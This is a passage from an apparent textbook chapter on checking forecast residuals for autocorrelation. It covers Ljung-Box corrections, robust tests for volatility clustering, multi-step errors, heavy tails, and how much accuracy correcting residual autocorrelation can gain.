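The corrected critical values depend on the fitted model and the lags tested, so the forecaster has to compute them for each series. The lag-1 value is easy to work out for a baseline with no fitted weights, because the statistic has one degree of freedom. The critical value rises from 3.84 to about 9.4, or to about 6.9 if the forecaster tests only at lags 1, 2, 3, 4, 12 and 24. A forecaster who looks only at the 24-lag statistic has no multiple testing problem, and the corrected value is almost the same as the usual one.

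McElroy and Monsell applied both sets of values to US retail sales from 1992 to 2007. For motor vehicle dealers and for restaurants and bars, the usual values rejected the fitted model at the 5% level and the corrected ones did not. But the correction can also reduce a test's power. The residuals for gasoline stations had a problem at lags 12 and 24, and a corrected test of those two lags rejected the model at 5%, but a corrected test of all 24 lags did not. A forecaster with monthly data who chooses a few plausible lags beforehand loses less power than one who tests every lag and corrects for it.

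McElroy and Monsell also suggest that if the statistics pass up to lag $m$ and fail at $m+1$, the correlation is at lag $m+1$. This works when one autocorrelation is large and the earlier ones are truly zero, but it fails for the previous section's example of 100 residuals with ten autocorrelations of 0.15. With the usual critical values, the Ljung-Box statistic passes for one to four lags and first fails at five, although the autocorrelation at lag 5 is no larger than the others.

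### Residuals whose variance changes

The plot limits and the Ljung-Box critical values assume independent residuals, which is a stronger condition than uncorrelated ones. Daily share returns are the standard counterexample. Their direction is close to unpredictable, but they show volatility clustering: large moves tend to follow large moves, whatever their sign. (A later section covers models of changing variance.)

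The numerator of $r_k$ is a sum of products $e_t e_{t-k}$. When large residuals occur near each other, some of these products are very large, and they are positive or negative at random. The average of $r_k$ stays near zero, but it varies more from sample to sample than the usual limits allow. For uncorrelated residuals with mean zero and a constant long-run variance, the formula in Dalla, Giraitis and Phillips (2020), in *Robust Tests for White Noise and Cross-Correlation*, amounts to

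$$\operatorname{Var}(r_k) \approx \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{E(e_t^2\, e_{t-k}^2)}{[E(e_t^2)]^2}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all possible samples. For independent residuals the second fraction equals 1, which gives the familiar $1/T$. Volatility clustering makes it larger than 1.

One of their examples can be worked out by hand. Let $e_t = \eta_t \eta_{t-1}$, where the $\eta$ are independent standard normal values. These residuals are uncorrelated, but a large $\eta_t$ makes both $e_t$ and $e_{t+1}$ large. At lag 1 the numerator of the fraction is $E(\eta_t^2)\,E(\eta_{t-1}^4)\,E(\eta_{t-2}^2) = 1 \times 3 \times 1 = 3$, and the denominator is 1. The correct limits are therefore $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, times as wide as the usual ones. With 300 residuals they are ±0.20 instead of ±0.11, and the usual limits give a false alarm at lag 1 about 26% of the time. A longer series doesn't help,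 because both sets of limits shrink at the same rate.

Variance that grows over time has a similar effect, even when the residuals are independent. Suppose their standard deviation rises in a straight line from zero, as it roughly might for a young, fast-growing business. The variance of every $r_k$ is then $1.8/T$. Each autocorrelation falls outside the usual limits 14% of the time, and a ten-lag Ljung-Box test at the 5% level rejects about 43% of the time.

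Stephen Taylor proposed a remedy in 1984, which Dalla and colleagues extended. It estimates the variance from the products themselves. Write $p_t = (e_t - \bar{e})(e_{t-k} - \bar{e})$, where $\bar{e}$ is the mean residual, and compute

$$\tilde{t}_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} p_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} p_t^2}}$$

If the residuals are uncorrelated and the series is long, $\tilde{t}_k$ is approximately standard normal, so it falls beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. This holds for both examples above. On the autocorrelation plot, the robust limits at lag $k$ are $\pm 1.96\, r_k/\tilde{t}_k$, so their width varies by lag.

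Taylor's version for several lags adds up the squares of $\tilde{t}_1, \dots, \tilde{t}_m$ and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution. This is correct only if the $\tilde{t}_k$ are uncorrelated, and under volatility clustering they may not be. Dalla and colleagues estimate the correlations between them, set to zero any that are not significant at the 1% level, and adjust the sum for the rest. In their simulations, the robust tests kept close to their intended size and had good power. If the insignificant correlations were not set to zero, the test over several lags was somewhat inaccurate when $m$ was large. On financial data, the standard tests were often significant when the robust tests were not.

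The robust tests suit the naive forecast especially well because its residuals are just the changes in the data, so they don't need the correction that fitted autoregressive weights would require. Volatility clustering makes the usual test reject too often, so a forecast that passes it, such as the naive forecast of the Dow Jones index (p-value 0.4), doesn't need to be rechecked for clustering.

### Forecasts made several steps ahead

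All the tests so far concern one-step errors. Errors of forecasts made two or more steps ahead are autocorrelated even when the forecasts are the best possible, because consecutive errors include some of the same shocks.

Take a random walk whose shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated and have variance $\sigma^2$. The best forecast of $y_t$ from two steps earlier is $y_{t-2}$, and its error is

$$u_t = y_t - y_{t-2} = \varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

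The next error is $u_{t+1} = \varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_t$. Both contain $\varepsilon_t$, so their covariance is $\sigma^2$. Each has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the correlation between them is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = 0.5$$

The error after that, $u_{t+2} = \varepsilon_{t+2} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, shares no terms with $u_t$, so the correlation at lag 2 is zero. By the same argument, the errors of $h$-step-ahead forecasts on a random walk have a correlation of $(h-k)/h$ at each lag $k$ below $h$, and zero from lag $h$ on. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, $h = 12$, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.92.

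A forecaster cannot use this correlation to improve the forecasts. Knowing $u_t$ would help correct the forecast of $y_{t+1}$, but the forecaster makes that forecast at time $t-1$, before $y_t$ has occurred. The latest error available is $u_{t-1}$, which is uncorrelated with $u_{t+1}$. In general, autocorrelation in $h$-step errors indicates a fault only at lag $h$ or beyond.

An ordinary Ljung-Box test does not allow for this correlation. With 100 two-step errors, lag 1 alone adds about 25 to the statistic, and the critical value for ten lags is 18.31. The usual plot limits are also too narrow at the later lags, because correlation at the early lags makes the later $r_k$ more variable. Bartlett's (1946) formula gives their variance as $1/T$ multiplied by one plus twice the sum of the squared correlations at lags 1 to $h-1$. For 100 errors on a random walk, two-step forecasts give a multiplier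 of 1.5 and limits of ±0.24 from lag 2 on, while 12-step forecasts give a multiplier of about 8 and limits of ±0.56 from lag 12 on. The Cumby-Huizinga test can allow for correlation up to lag $h-1$ and test the lags after it. The simplest solution is to run the diagnostics on one-step errors only.

For a seasonal naive forecast, whether residual autocorrelation matters depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. With monthly data, the residuals are $y_t - y_{t-12}$ whether the forecast is for one month ahead or twelve. If the series is a random walk, they have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.92. This is a serious fault when forecasting next month's value, because the forecast ignores the last 11 months of data. When forecasting a year ahead, the autocorrelation arises only because consecutive errors share 11 of their 12 monthly changes.

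### Very heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under the normal curve. The Ljung-Box test tolerates this up to a point, then fails badly, and often in the reassuring direction. (A single bad record can also create autocorrelation, which a later section covers.)

Burns illustrates the failure with a series of standard normal values and two outliers of about 100. Suppose there are 1,000 values and the outliers are 37 steps apart. They raise the denominator of every $r_k$ from about 1,000 to about 21,000. The numerators grow much less, so most autocorrelations shrink to less than a third of their usual size. A 15-lag statistic would average about 1.4 instead of 15, which gives a p-value very close to 1. At lag 37, the numerator includes the product of the two outliers, so $r_{37}$ jumps to about 0.48 and adds more than 200 to the statistic. The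 residuals therefore look like nearly perfect white noise if the test stops at 36 lags, but adding lag 37 gives overwhelming evidence against white noise, and both results reflect the two outliers rather than the other 998 values.

Burns instead suggests replacing each residual with its rank (1 for the smallest, 2 for the next), subtracting the average rank, and applying the Ljung-Box formula to the result. An outlier of 100 then has no more effect than any other largest value. The table gives more results from the simulations in the previous section, all with independent data and 15 lags. Each figure is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the actual and ideal distributions of p-values.

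| Data | Ljung-Box, 100 values | Ljung-Box, 10,000 values | Ranks, 100 values | Ranks, 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Cauchy | 53 | 86 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Squares of Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 34 | 39 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Student's t distribution has heavier tails the fewer its degrees of freedom. Burns reports that fits to daily financial returns often give 5 to 8 degrees of freedom, so the distribution in the table's second row has heavier tails than most return series. With 1,000 values from that distribution, the gap was only 1.5 points, so for ordinary residuals, heavy tails alone are rarely a reason to distrust the test unless the series is short. The Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, is much more extreme than anything most forecasters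 will see.

The last row matters more in practice, because analysts often test squared residuals for patterns in the variance, and squaring makes the tails much heavier. Burns fitted an eight-parameter model of changing variance to 4,292 daily returns on the S&P 500 index of American shares, then divided each residual by its estimated standard deviation and squared the result. The Ljung-Box test on these squared values gave a p-value of 0.9943, which looks like a perfect fit. The same test on their ranks gave a p-value of 0.0012.

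The rank test had almost as much power as the ordinary test on normal data with correlation between neighbouring values. On Cauchy data, it did as well with 1,000 values as the ordinary test did with 10,000. Burns prefers the ordinary test for tails no heavier than those of a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, and the rank test for heavier ones. Ranking doesn't solve the problem of volatility clustering, though, because large rises and falls still get extreme ranks and occur close together.

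Ranking also doesn't help when a series has only two values. A forecaster might record a 1 whenever the outcome falls outside a 95% prediction interval and a 0 otherwise, then test whether the misses are autocorrelated. With 100 forecasts, there are only about five misses, and the gap in Burns's simulations with 15 lags was 25 points. The gap fell to 4 points with 1,000 forecasts and to under 1 point with 10,000.

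### Short series and diluted lags

Autocorrelation tests can miss a strong pattern in a short series. If the true autocorrelation at some lag equals the plot limit, which is 0.40 for two years of monthly residuals, the estimate falls inside the limits about half the time. Detecting a correlation of $\rho$ four times out of five takes roughly $(2.8/\rho)^2$ residuals. For $\rho = 0.2$ that is 196, and for $\rho = 0.1$ it is 784, or 65 years of monthly data. In very long series, even trivial correlations become statistically significant.

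A Ljung-Box test over many lags can also miss a seasonal pattern, because the other lags dilute the correlation at the seasonal one. Suppose 100 monthly residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.3 at lag 12 and none elsewhere. In large-sample theory, a 5% test of lag 12 alone detects it 85% of the time. A Ljung-Box test over 12 lags detects it about 45% of the time, and one over 24 lags, the usual advice for monthly data, about 33%. A forecaster with monthly data should also check lag 12 separately, and decide to do so before seeing the plot. Picking the largest of 24 autocorrelations and testing it as if it were the only one brings back the multiple testing problem.

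### A test for one lag at a time

Biswas and Kashlak (2026), in *Random Invariance Testing on Quadratic Form Statistics with Application to Autocorrelation*, developed a test for a single chosen lag $k$. It treats the $T$ residuals as the coordinates of one point in $T$-dimensional space. If the residuals are normal white noise, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so rotating the point at random gives an equally probable data set. The p-value is the share of rotations whose lag-$k$ autocorrelation is at least as large as the observed one. Generating random rotations is slow when $T$ is large, so they derived a formula that approximates the p-value directly.

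The rotation test and the Breusch-Godfrey test gave different results on monthly sunspot data from January 1900 to February 2025 (1,502 months). Both were applied to what remained after taking logarithms and removing a smooth curve. With an 18-month smoothing window, the Breusch-Godfrey test rejected the hypothesis of no autocorrelation at the 0.1% level for every number of lags from 1 to 24, while the rotation test flagged only lags 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. An autoregression on the previous value was then fitted to remove the lag-1 correlation. After that, the Breusch-Godfrey test still rejected with six or more lags, while the rotation test flagged only lags 6 and 9.

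The two sets of results are compatible because the strong correlation at lag 6 affects every Breusch-Godfrey test that includes that lag. A single strong correlation had the same effect in the investment regression in the previous section.

The solar results need some caution because the flagged lags depended on the smoothing. The strongest correlations were at lags 2 and 3 with a 6-month window, and at lag 6 with a 12-month window. A 6-, 12- or 18-month average reaches 3, 6 or 9 months to each side, which is close to the flagged lags, so subtracting the smooth curve probably created much of this correlation. Lag 135 is more convincing because it corresponds to 11.25 years, close to the known solar cycle. It also stood out with all three windows, though less clearly with the widest, when Biswas and Kashlak tested all lags up to 160 and corrected for multiple testing.

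Although the rotation test is derived differently, in a long series it gives nearly the same result as dividing $r_k$ by its standard error and looking it up in a normal table. This is because each autocorrelation has the same variance under random rotation that Ljung and Box used. In the simulations, the rotation test at lag 1 had the same power as one-lag Breusch-Godfrey and Ljung-Box tests. It did better than both when the only correlation was at lag 3 and those tests had to cover lags 1 to 3, which diluted their power as described above. When the correlation was at several lags, the rotation test often did worse unless Biswas and Kashlak combined its p-values.

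Rotation also assumes that all residuals have the same variance, so it does not protect against volatility clustering. Their paper considers randomly flipping the sign of each residual as an alternative. This leaves each residual's size and position unchanged, so the variance can differ between periods as long as positive and negative errors are equally likely.

### Wrong models that pass

Passing an autocorrelation test rules out only the faults that the test was likely to detect. The *Box-Pierce test* page in the documentation for JDemetra+, a seasonal adjustment program, warns that both portmanteau tests sometimes fail to reject a poorly fitting model.

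McElroy and Monsell (2012), in *The Multiple Testing Problem for Box-Pierce Statistics*, the earlier version of their article, calculate how little autocorrelation a wrong model can leave in its residuals. Suppose each value of a series is a new shock plus $\theta$ times the previous shock, and the forecaster fits an autoregression on the previous value. In a long series, the fitted weight approaches $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$. For $\theta = 0.5$ that is 0.4, and by their formulas the residuals have autocorrelations of 0.08 at lag 1, -0.19 at lag 2 and zero after that. Both nonzero values are inside the plot limits for 100 residuals, so a typical plot would show nothing unusual. In the most extreme case, as $\theta$ approaches 1, the autocorrelations reach only 0.17 and -0.33.

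Hassani, Mashhad and colleagues (2025), in *White Noise and Its Misapplications*, used the Ljung-Box test to choose between models. They simulated 5,000 series from an ARMA model with two autoregressive and two moving average weights, and for each series picked the smallest model that passed at the 5% level. The chosen model had the correct number of each type of weight in 51.4% of cases, so nearly half the chosen models passed with the wrong structure. This happened partly because a smaller model can come close to the true one. The true model's moving average part is equivalent to two successive steps with weights of about -0.71 and -0.14, and omitting the weaker step leaves little autocorrelation to detect. Each pass is also less informative because the procedure keeps trying models until one passes.

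### The sum of the autocorrelations

Hassani and colleagues raise a more basic objection, to the theory behind the tests. As the previous section explained, the autocorrelations of any series at lags 1 to $T-1$ add up to exactly -1/2, so they cannot all be independent with mean zero, even for white noise. Hassani and colleagues therefore question the usual limits and the tests built on them.

The constraint is real, but it is spread over all $T-1$ lags. Biswas and Kashlak calculated the average autocorrelation at lag $k$ over all possible orderings of the same $T$ values:

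$$-\frac{T-k}{T(T-1)}$$

Subtracting the sample mean makes the sample autocorrelations of independent residuals slightly negative on average. These averages sum to -1/2 over all lags. With 100 residuals, the average at lag 1 is -0.01, about a twentieth of the limit drawn on the autocorrelation plot. Averages of that size add about 0.1 to a ten-lag Ljung-Box statistic, whose expected value is 10.

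Hassani and colleagues also looked for dependence between the autocorrelations. They simulated 5,000 white noise series of 1,000 values and computed the correlation between each pair of the first 25 sample autocorrelations. These correlations ranged from about -0.04 to 0.04, and some were significant at the 5% level. Independent autocorrelations would give roughly the same results. With 5,000 series, each correlation has a standard error of 0.014, so by chance one or two of the 300 pairs should fall outside ±0.04 and about 15 should be significant at the 5% level.

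The constraint that sample autocorrelations sum to -1/2 across all lags makes no practical difference at the lags forecasters normally test, but it has more effect when the number of lags is a large share of the series length. With 100 residuals, the first 50 lags account for about three quarters of the -1/2, and Burns had already found Ljung-Box p-values unreliable with that many lags.

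## How much accuracy could the remaining autocorrelation be worth?

For a series of length $T$ with lag-1 residual autocorrelation $r_1$, the Ljung-Box statistic at one lag is roughly $T r_1^2$, so any nonzero autocorrelation becomes significant if the series is long enough. The accuracy a forecaster can gain by modelling it depends mainly on $r_1^2$, not on $T$. Modelling a significant autocorrelation in a long series may therefore improve accuracy by almost nothing, while modelling one that is not significant in a short series may improve it by several percent.

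### Correcting the forecast with the last residual

Take residuals with mean zero, variance $s^2$ and lag-1 autocorrelation $r_1$, and suppose the forecaster adds $b$ times the latest residual to the next forecast. The mean squared error (MSE) becomes

$$E(e_{T+1} - b\,e_T)^2 = s^2(1 - 2br_1 + b^2)$$

This is smallest at $b = r_1$, where it equals $s^2(1 - r_1^2)$. The correction removes a share $r_1^2$ of the MSE, whether the autocorrelation is positive or negative. The RMSE, which is in the units of the data, falls by a smaller share, $1 - \sqrt{1 - r_1^2}$:

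| Size of $r_1$ | MSE removed | RMSE removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.6% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 28.6% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56.4% |

Correcting for a small autocorrelation improves accuracy very little because the gain depends on the square of the autocorrelation. At $b = 2r_1$ the MSE is back at $s^2$, so a correction twice as large as it should be gains nothing, and a larger one makes the forecast worse.

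### Using all the past residuals

Older residuals can add to the gain. Bingham (2011), in *Szegö's Theorem and its Probabilistic Descendants*, gives the standard result, which comes from a procedure called the Durbin-Levinson recursion. If $\alpha_j$ is the partial autocorrelation at lag $j$, the best linear correction from the last $n$ residuals leaves an MSE of

$$v_n = s^2 \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \alpha_j^2)$$

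The recursion adds one residual at a time. If the forecaster already uses the last $j-1$ residuals, the next one back can help only through the part of it that those residuals don't explain. The correlation between that part and the remaining error is $\alpha_j$, so the rule for a single residual applies again, and the MSE is multiplied by a further $1 - \alpha_j^2$.

The earlier example of 200 naive-forecast residuals had $r_1 = -0.40$ and no significant autocorrelation at later lags. If the later autocorrelations are truly zero, the partial autocorrelations are -0.40, -0.19, -0.09, -0.05 and so on. Using the latest residual to correct the next forecast then reduces the MSE by 16%. Using the latest two reduces it by 19.0%, three by 19.8% and four by 19.9%, and the reduction approaches 20% as more are added.

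A moving average model gives the same limit more directly. Residuals with these autocorrelations follow

$$e_t = \varepsilon_t - 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

where the shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are white noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The lag-1 autocorrelation of this model is $-0.5/(1 + 0.25) = -0.40$, and the variance of the residuals is $1.25\sigma^2$. A forecaster who knows the latest shock can predict the second term and is left with only the new shock, whose variance is $\sigma^2$. The MSE falls from 1.25 to 1, which is 20%, and the RMSE falls by 10.6%. (For a naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.5$ makes exactly this correction, as a later section explains.)

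The value of $r_1$ alone doesn't determine the total gain. If the residuals instead followed an autoregression with a weight of -0.40 on the previous value, their lag-2 autocorrelation would be 0.16. Every partial autocorrelation after the first would be zero, so the total gain would be 16%. The lag-2 autocorrelation in the example was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.08, which favours the moving average model only slightly.

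The product formula assumes that the residuals are stationary, meaning that their variance and autocorrelations don't change over time. Bingham calls this a strong restriction and "one unlikely to be satisfied exactly in practice". If the forecaster keeps correcting with -0.40 after the true autocorrelation has weakened to -0.20, the gain is zero, and if the autocorrelation disappears, the correction makes the MSE 16% larger. The formula also covers only linear corrections, so a nonlinear rule might gain more. Finally, it assumes known autocorrelations, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate them.

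### The cost of estimation

An estimated weight $\hat{b}$ differs from the true weight $b$, which adds an error of $(\hat{b} - b)e_T$ to the forecast. For an autoregression on the previous residual, the variance of $\hat{b}$ is about $(1 - r_1^2)/T$. The variance of $e_T$ is $\sigma^2/(1 - r_1^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the MSE that no linear correction can remove. Multiplying the two gives an extra squared error of $\sigma^2/T$, so estimating one weight raises the squared error by about $1/T$ of $\sigma^2$, or 2% with 50 residuals.

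Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, proved a general version. When a forecaster fits an autoregression with $k$ weights to $N$ observations, the squared error exceeds $\sigma^2$ by approximately

$$\frac{k}{N}\sigma^2 + \text{(the error from omitting longer lags)}$$

Each added weight increases the first term and reduces the second. Earlier theory assumed that the forecaster fits the model to one series and forecasts an independent copy of it. Ing and Wei showed that the approximation also holds when the forecaster fits the model to a series and forecasts that same series, as forecasters do in practice.

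The first term can cancel nearly all of a large gain. In an earlier section's example, the first ten autocorrelations of 100 residuals were all 0.15. By the product formula, using the last ten residuals together removes 9.6% of the MSE, while using any one alone would remove only 2.25%. But estimating ten separate weights raises the remaining MSE by about 10%, which leaves a net gain of about 0.5%. Since the ten best weights are equal here, the forecaster could instead estimate a single weight on the average of the last ten residuals. This raises the remaining MSE by only 1%, for a net gain of nearly 9%.

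### Why a 5% test is too strict

A correction with one estimated weight improves the forecast if the true squared autocorrelation exceeds about $1/T$. A 5% test detects autocorrelation only if the estimated $r_1^2$ exceeds $3.84/T$. A true autocorrelation between $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $1.96/\sqrt{T}$ is therefore worth correcting, but the test will miss it more often than not.

The same trade-off appears in regression. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, start from the result that a forecaster should keep a predictor if its non-centrality (roughly, the true coefficient divided by its standard error) exceeds 1. They derived results for a small model with a structural break (a sudden change in the process) around the time of the forecast, simulated larger ones, and found that the rule still applied. They take this as support for selecting variables at looser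 significance levels than usual. A 5% test keeps a predictor with a non-centrality of exactly 1 only 17% of the time.

Forecasters don't know the true value, though, and have to decide from the estimate. One alternative to a 5% test is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which Ing and Wei write as

$$\text{AIC}(k) = \log \hat{\sigma}_k^2 + \frac{2k}{n}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_k^2$ is the average squared residual of the model with $k$ weights and $n$ is the length of the series. The forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. For a single weight, this amounts to making the correction when the estimated $r_1^2$ exceeds about $2/T$. The 2 allows for the cost of estimation and for the fact that a squared estimate is too high by about $1/T$ on average.

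Large-sample theory gives the approximate cost of each policy. With 100 residuals, the extra MSE compared with a forecaster who knows the true weight is:

| True $r_1$ | Never correct | Always correct | Correct if significant at 5% | Correct if AIC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

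The 5% test loses less accuracy than always correcting only when there is little or no remaining autocorrelation, and in that case never correcting loses even less. At a true autocorrelation of 0.2, the test loses more than twice as much accuracy as always correcting, because it leaves out a useful correction nearly half the time. A forecaster considering just one plausible correction does better with AIC or with no test. Testing becomes more useful when there are many candidates and most are worthless, since each unnecessary weight reduces accuracy by another 1%.

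Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, goes further and concludes from a review of earlier literature that significance tests harm scientific progress. The first row of the table is a reason not to give them up entirely, because testing does reduce the harm from chasing patterns that aren't there. But demanding significance can also keep a weak baseline in use. Costantini and Kunst (2021), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, used simulations to study forecasters who switch to a more complex model only if its forecasts are significantly more accurate than the simple one's. In many settings, adding this requirement to a plain comparison of forecast errors did not improve accuracy.

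### Significant but useless, useful but not significant

Instead of a p-value, a forecaster can calculate a confidence interval for $r_1$ and convert it into a range for the gain. The standard error is about $\sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)/T}$. The results for three series, counting only the correction from the last residual, are:

| Residuals | $r_1$ | Plot limits | MSE removed | 95% range for the gain | Estimation cost |
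|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | ±0.02 | 0.09% | 0.01% to 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 200 | -0.40 | ±0.14 | 16% | 7% to 28% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 0.25 | ±0.31 | 6% | 0% to 30% | 2.5% |

The autocorrelation in the longest series is three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.003, which is enough to establish that it exists. But even if its true value were at the top of the confidence interval, modelling it would reduce the RMSE by little more than 0.1%, which hardly matters.

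For 40 residuals, the p-value is about 0.1, and the possible gain ranges from none to very large. The 6% figure is optimistic, because subtracting 2.5 percentage points for the upward bias of the squared autocorrelation estimate and another 2.5 for the accuracy lost to estimation error leaves an expected gain of a little over 1%. Making the correction is still reasonable, particularly if the forecaster has seen similar autocorrelation in related series.

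Hyndman expects residuals to fail the Ljung-Box test given enough data, because no model captures all the information in a series. He thinks the only question is whether the forecaster can find a better model, and sometimes there isn't one.

### Electricity demand in France

Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, ran the standard tests on a model of French electricity demand. The analysis also appears in a doctoral thesis, Doumèche (2025), *Physics-informed machine learning*. The model added together smooth curves for temperature and the time of year, plus effects for the day of the week and daylight saving time. They fitted it to data from 2014 to 2017 and examined its errors for all 35,040 half-hours of 2018 and 2019. Strictly, these are forecast errors, not residuals, because the model was not fitted to those years, although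 it used the actual temperatures rather than forecasts of them.

Every test rejected its null hypothesis with a p-value below $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$. The errors did not average zero, were not normally distributed, and were autocorrelated according to a Ljung-Box test over one day. The paper and the thesis still judge the impact of whatever the model left out to be moderate, because the model performs well. Its absolute errors average 2.1% of demand, and its RMSE is 1.6 gigawatts (GW).

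That judgement is right about the bias, because removing the mean error of -0.14 GW would reduce the MSE by less than 1%. The evidence for the bias is also weaker than the p-value suggests. The reported 95% interval, -0.16 to -0.12 GW, assumes independent errors. If the 48 errors within each day were nearly identical, there would be only 730 independent values, and the interval would run from about -0.26 to -0.02 GW.

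The autocorrelation is worth far more. A similar published model that also uses demand on the previous day and in the previous week had an RMSE of 1.2 GW, which means an MSE 44% lower. It differs in other ways too, including a long-term trend, so not all of the 44% comes from past demand. Doumèche and colleagues also report a cleaner comparison, in which they added only past demand to a model of temperature and calendar effects:

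| Period | RMSE without past demand | RMSE with past demand | MSE removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal period, July to September | 1.33 GW | 0.89 GW | 55% |
| Energy-saving period, winter 2022-2023 | 5.60 GW | 2.61 GW | 78% |

These gains are more than moderate for someone who has to schedule power stations for tomorrow. But Doumèche and colleagues left past demand out of the first model because they wanted to estimate how much electricity France saved during the energy crisis, which requires a forecast of what demand would have been if behaviour had not changed. Using this model, they estimated the saving at 10.6%. A model that used the previous day's demand would have adapted to the lower level within days, and most of the saving would have disappeared from its errors.

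### Effect-size cut-offs

Some analysts with very long series replace the significance test with a fixed limit on the size of the autocorrelation. In *High-Precision Multi-Period Analysis of the Ellipsoidal Variable Candidate TIC 470127886*, Weerasinghe (2025) fitted three sine waves to 145,374 satellite measurements of a star's brightness. The largest residual autocorrelation was 0.098, at lag 1, and all later ones were below 0.05. The significance limits on an autocorrelation plot are ±0.005 for a series this long, and the Ljung-Box test rejected white noise. Weerasinghe still accepted the model, treating any autocorrelation below 0.20 as negligible and citing Cohen's 1988 book on statistical power for that limit.

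For one-step forecasting, the conclusion is reasonable, because an autocorrelation of 0.098 is worth about 1% of the MSE and 0.5% of the RMSE. The cut-off of 0.20 is harder to defend as a general rule. A lag-1 autocorrelation of that size is worth 4% of the MSE, which may or may not be negligible. Weerasinghe also accepts any Durbin-Watson statistic between 1.4 and 2.6, which corresponds to lag-1 autocorrelations of up to 0.30, so residuals with $r_1 = 0.25$ would pass the Durbin-Watson check but fail the 0.20 cut-off. A limit on each lag separately also misses patterns spread over many lags. The ten autocorrelations of 0.15 are all below 0.20, but together they are worth 9.6% of the MSE.

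A forecaster can instead work backwards from the smallest improvement worth having. If that is a share $g$ of the RMSE, the matching cut-off for a single lag is

$$|r_1| = \sqrt{1 - (1-g)^2}$$

A 1% improvement in RMSE corresponds to a residual autocorrelation of 0.14, 2% to 0.20, 5% to 0.31 and 10% to 0.44. A retailer that stocks thousands of products and holds safety stock in proportion to each product's forecast RMSE might find 1% worthwhile, since it can automate the correction. A manager who forecasts one series by hand each quarter might not bother for less than 10%.

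The gain also depends on the forecast horizon. With the moving average residuals from the earlier example, the naive forecast's MSE at $h$ steps ahead is $(1 + 0.25h)\sigma^2$, and the correction reduces it by $0.25\sigma^2$ at every horizon. That is a reduction of 20% at one month ahead, 10% at six months and about 6% at a year. The same value of $r_1$ could therefore justify a new model for next month's orders but be too small to matter for next year's budget.

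Other uses need a much stricter cut-off than forecasting does. The variance of an average of $T$ residuals is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{T}\left(1 + 2\sum_k r_k\right)$$

so small autocorrelations of the same sign add up without being squared. Suppose the star's residuals had an autocorrelation of 0.098 at lag 1 and 0.02 at each of the next 50 lags. All of these are far below 0.20, yet the standard error of the average brightness would be about 1.8 times what it would be with independent residuals. The measurements are two minutes apart and the star's cycles last several days, so the standard errors of the amplitudes would grow by nearly the same factor. Weerasinghe calculated the uncertainty of the amplitudes partly by resampling individual residuals as if they were independent, which would miss this.

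## Can uncorrelated residuals still hide structure?

Residuals can pass every autocorrelation test and still be partly predictable, because a lack of correlation only rules out a straight-line relationship between a residual and the earlier ones. The earlier residuals give no information about the next one only if the residuals are independent, which is a stronger condition.

Suppose each daily residual is either 1 or 3 units in size, and a fair coin decides its sign. Nine times out of ten, the size is the same as the day before. The autocorrelation is zero at every lag because the coin tosses are independent, and no forecast of the next residual does better than forecasting zero. But after a residual of -3, the next one has a 90% chance of being -3 or +3, so the forecaster should widen the prediction interval. The pattern appears in the squared residuals, which have an autocorrelation of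 0.8 at lag 1 and 0.64 at lag 2.

Uncorrelated residuals can also follow a nonlinear rule that predicts the next value itself, or have correlations that change partway through the series and cancel out overall. For example, residuals with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.3 in the first half and -0.3 in the second have an overall lag-1 autocorrelation near zero, although a forecaster could have used the pattern in either half.

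### The McLeod-Li test

McLeod and Li tested for volatility clustering by applying a portmanteau test to the squared residuals (*Diagnostic Checking ARMA Time Series Models Using Squared-Residual Autocorrelations*, 1983). The statistic is the Ljung-Box formula with the autocorrelations of the squared residuals instead of the residuals themselves. Over $h$ lags, the forecaster compares it with a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom. The number of fitted ARMA weights isn't subtracted from $h$, because fitting them hardly affects the autocorrelations of the squares.

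The test's false alarm rate stays close to the intended level even in short series. Mahdi (2020), in *New Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Time Series Models*, simulated 1,000 series from each of five ARMA models, with normal or slightly heavy-tailed shocks, and fitted the correct model to each. At the 5% level, the test gave false alarms in 3.9% to 5.2% of series with 100 values and 4.6% to 5.5% of those with 300. Mahdi also simulated series of 200 values from a model whose volatility rises and falls slowly, and the test detected this 83% of the time with four lags and 78% with 20.

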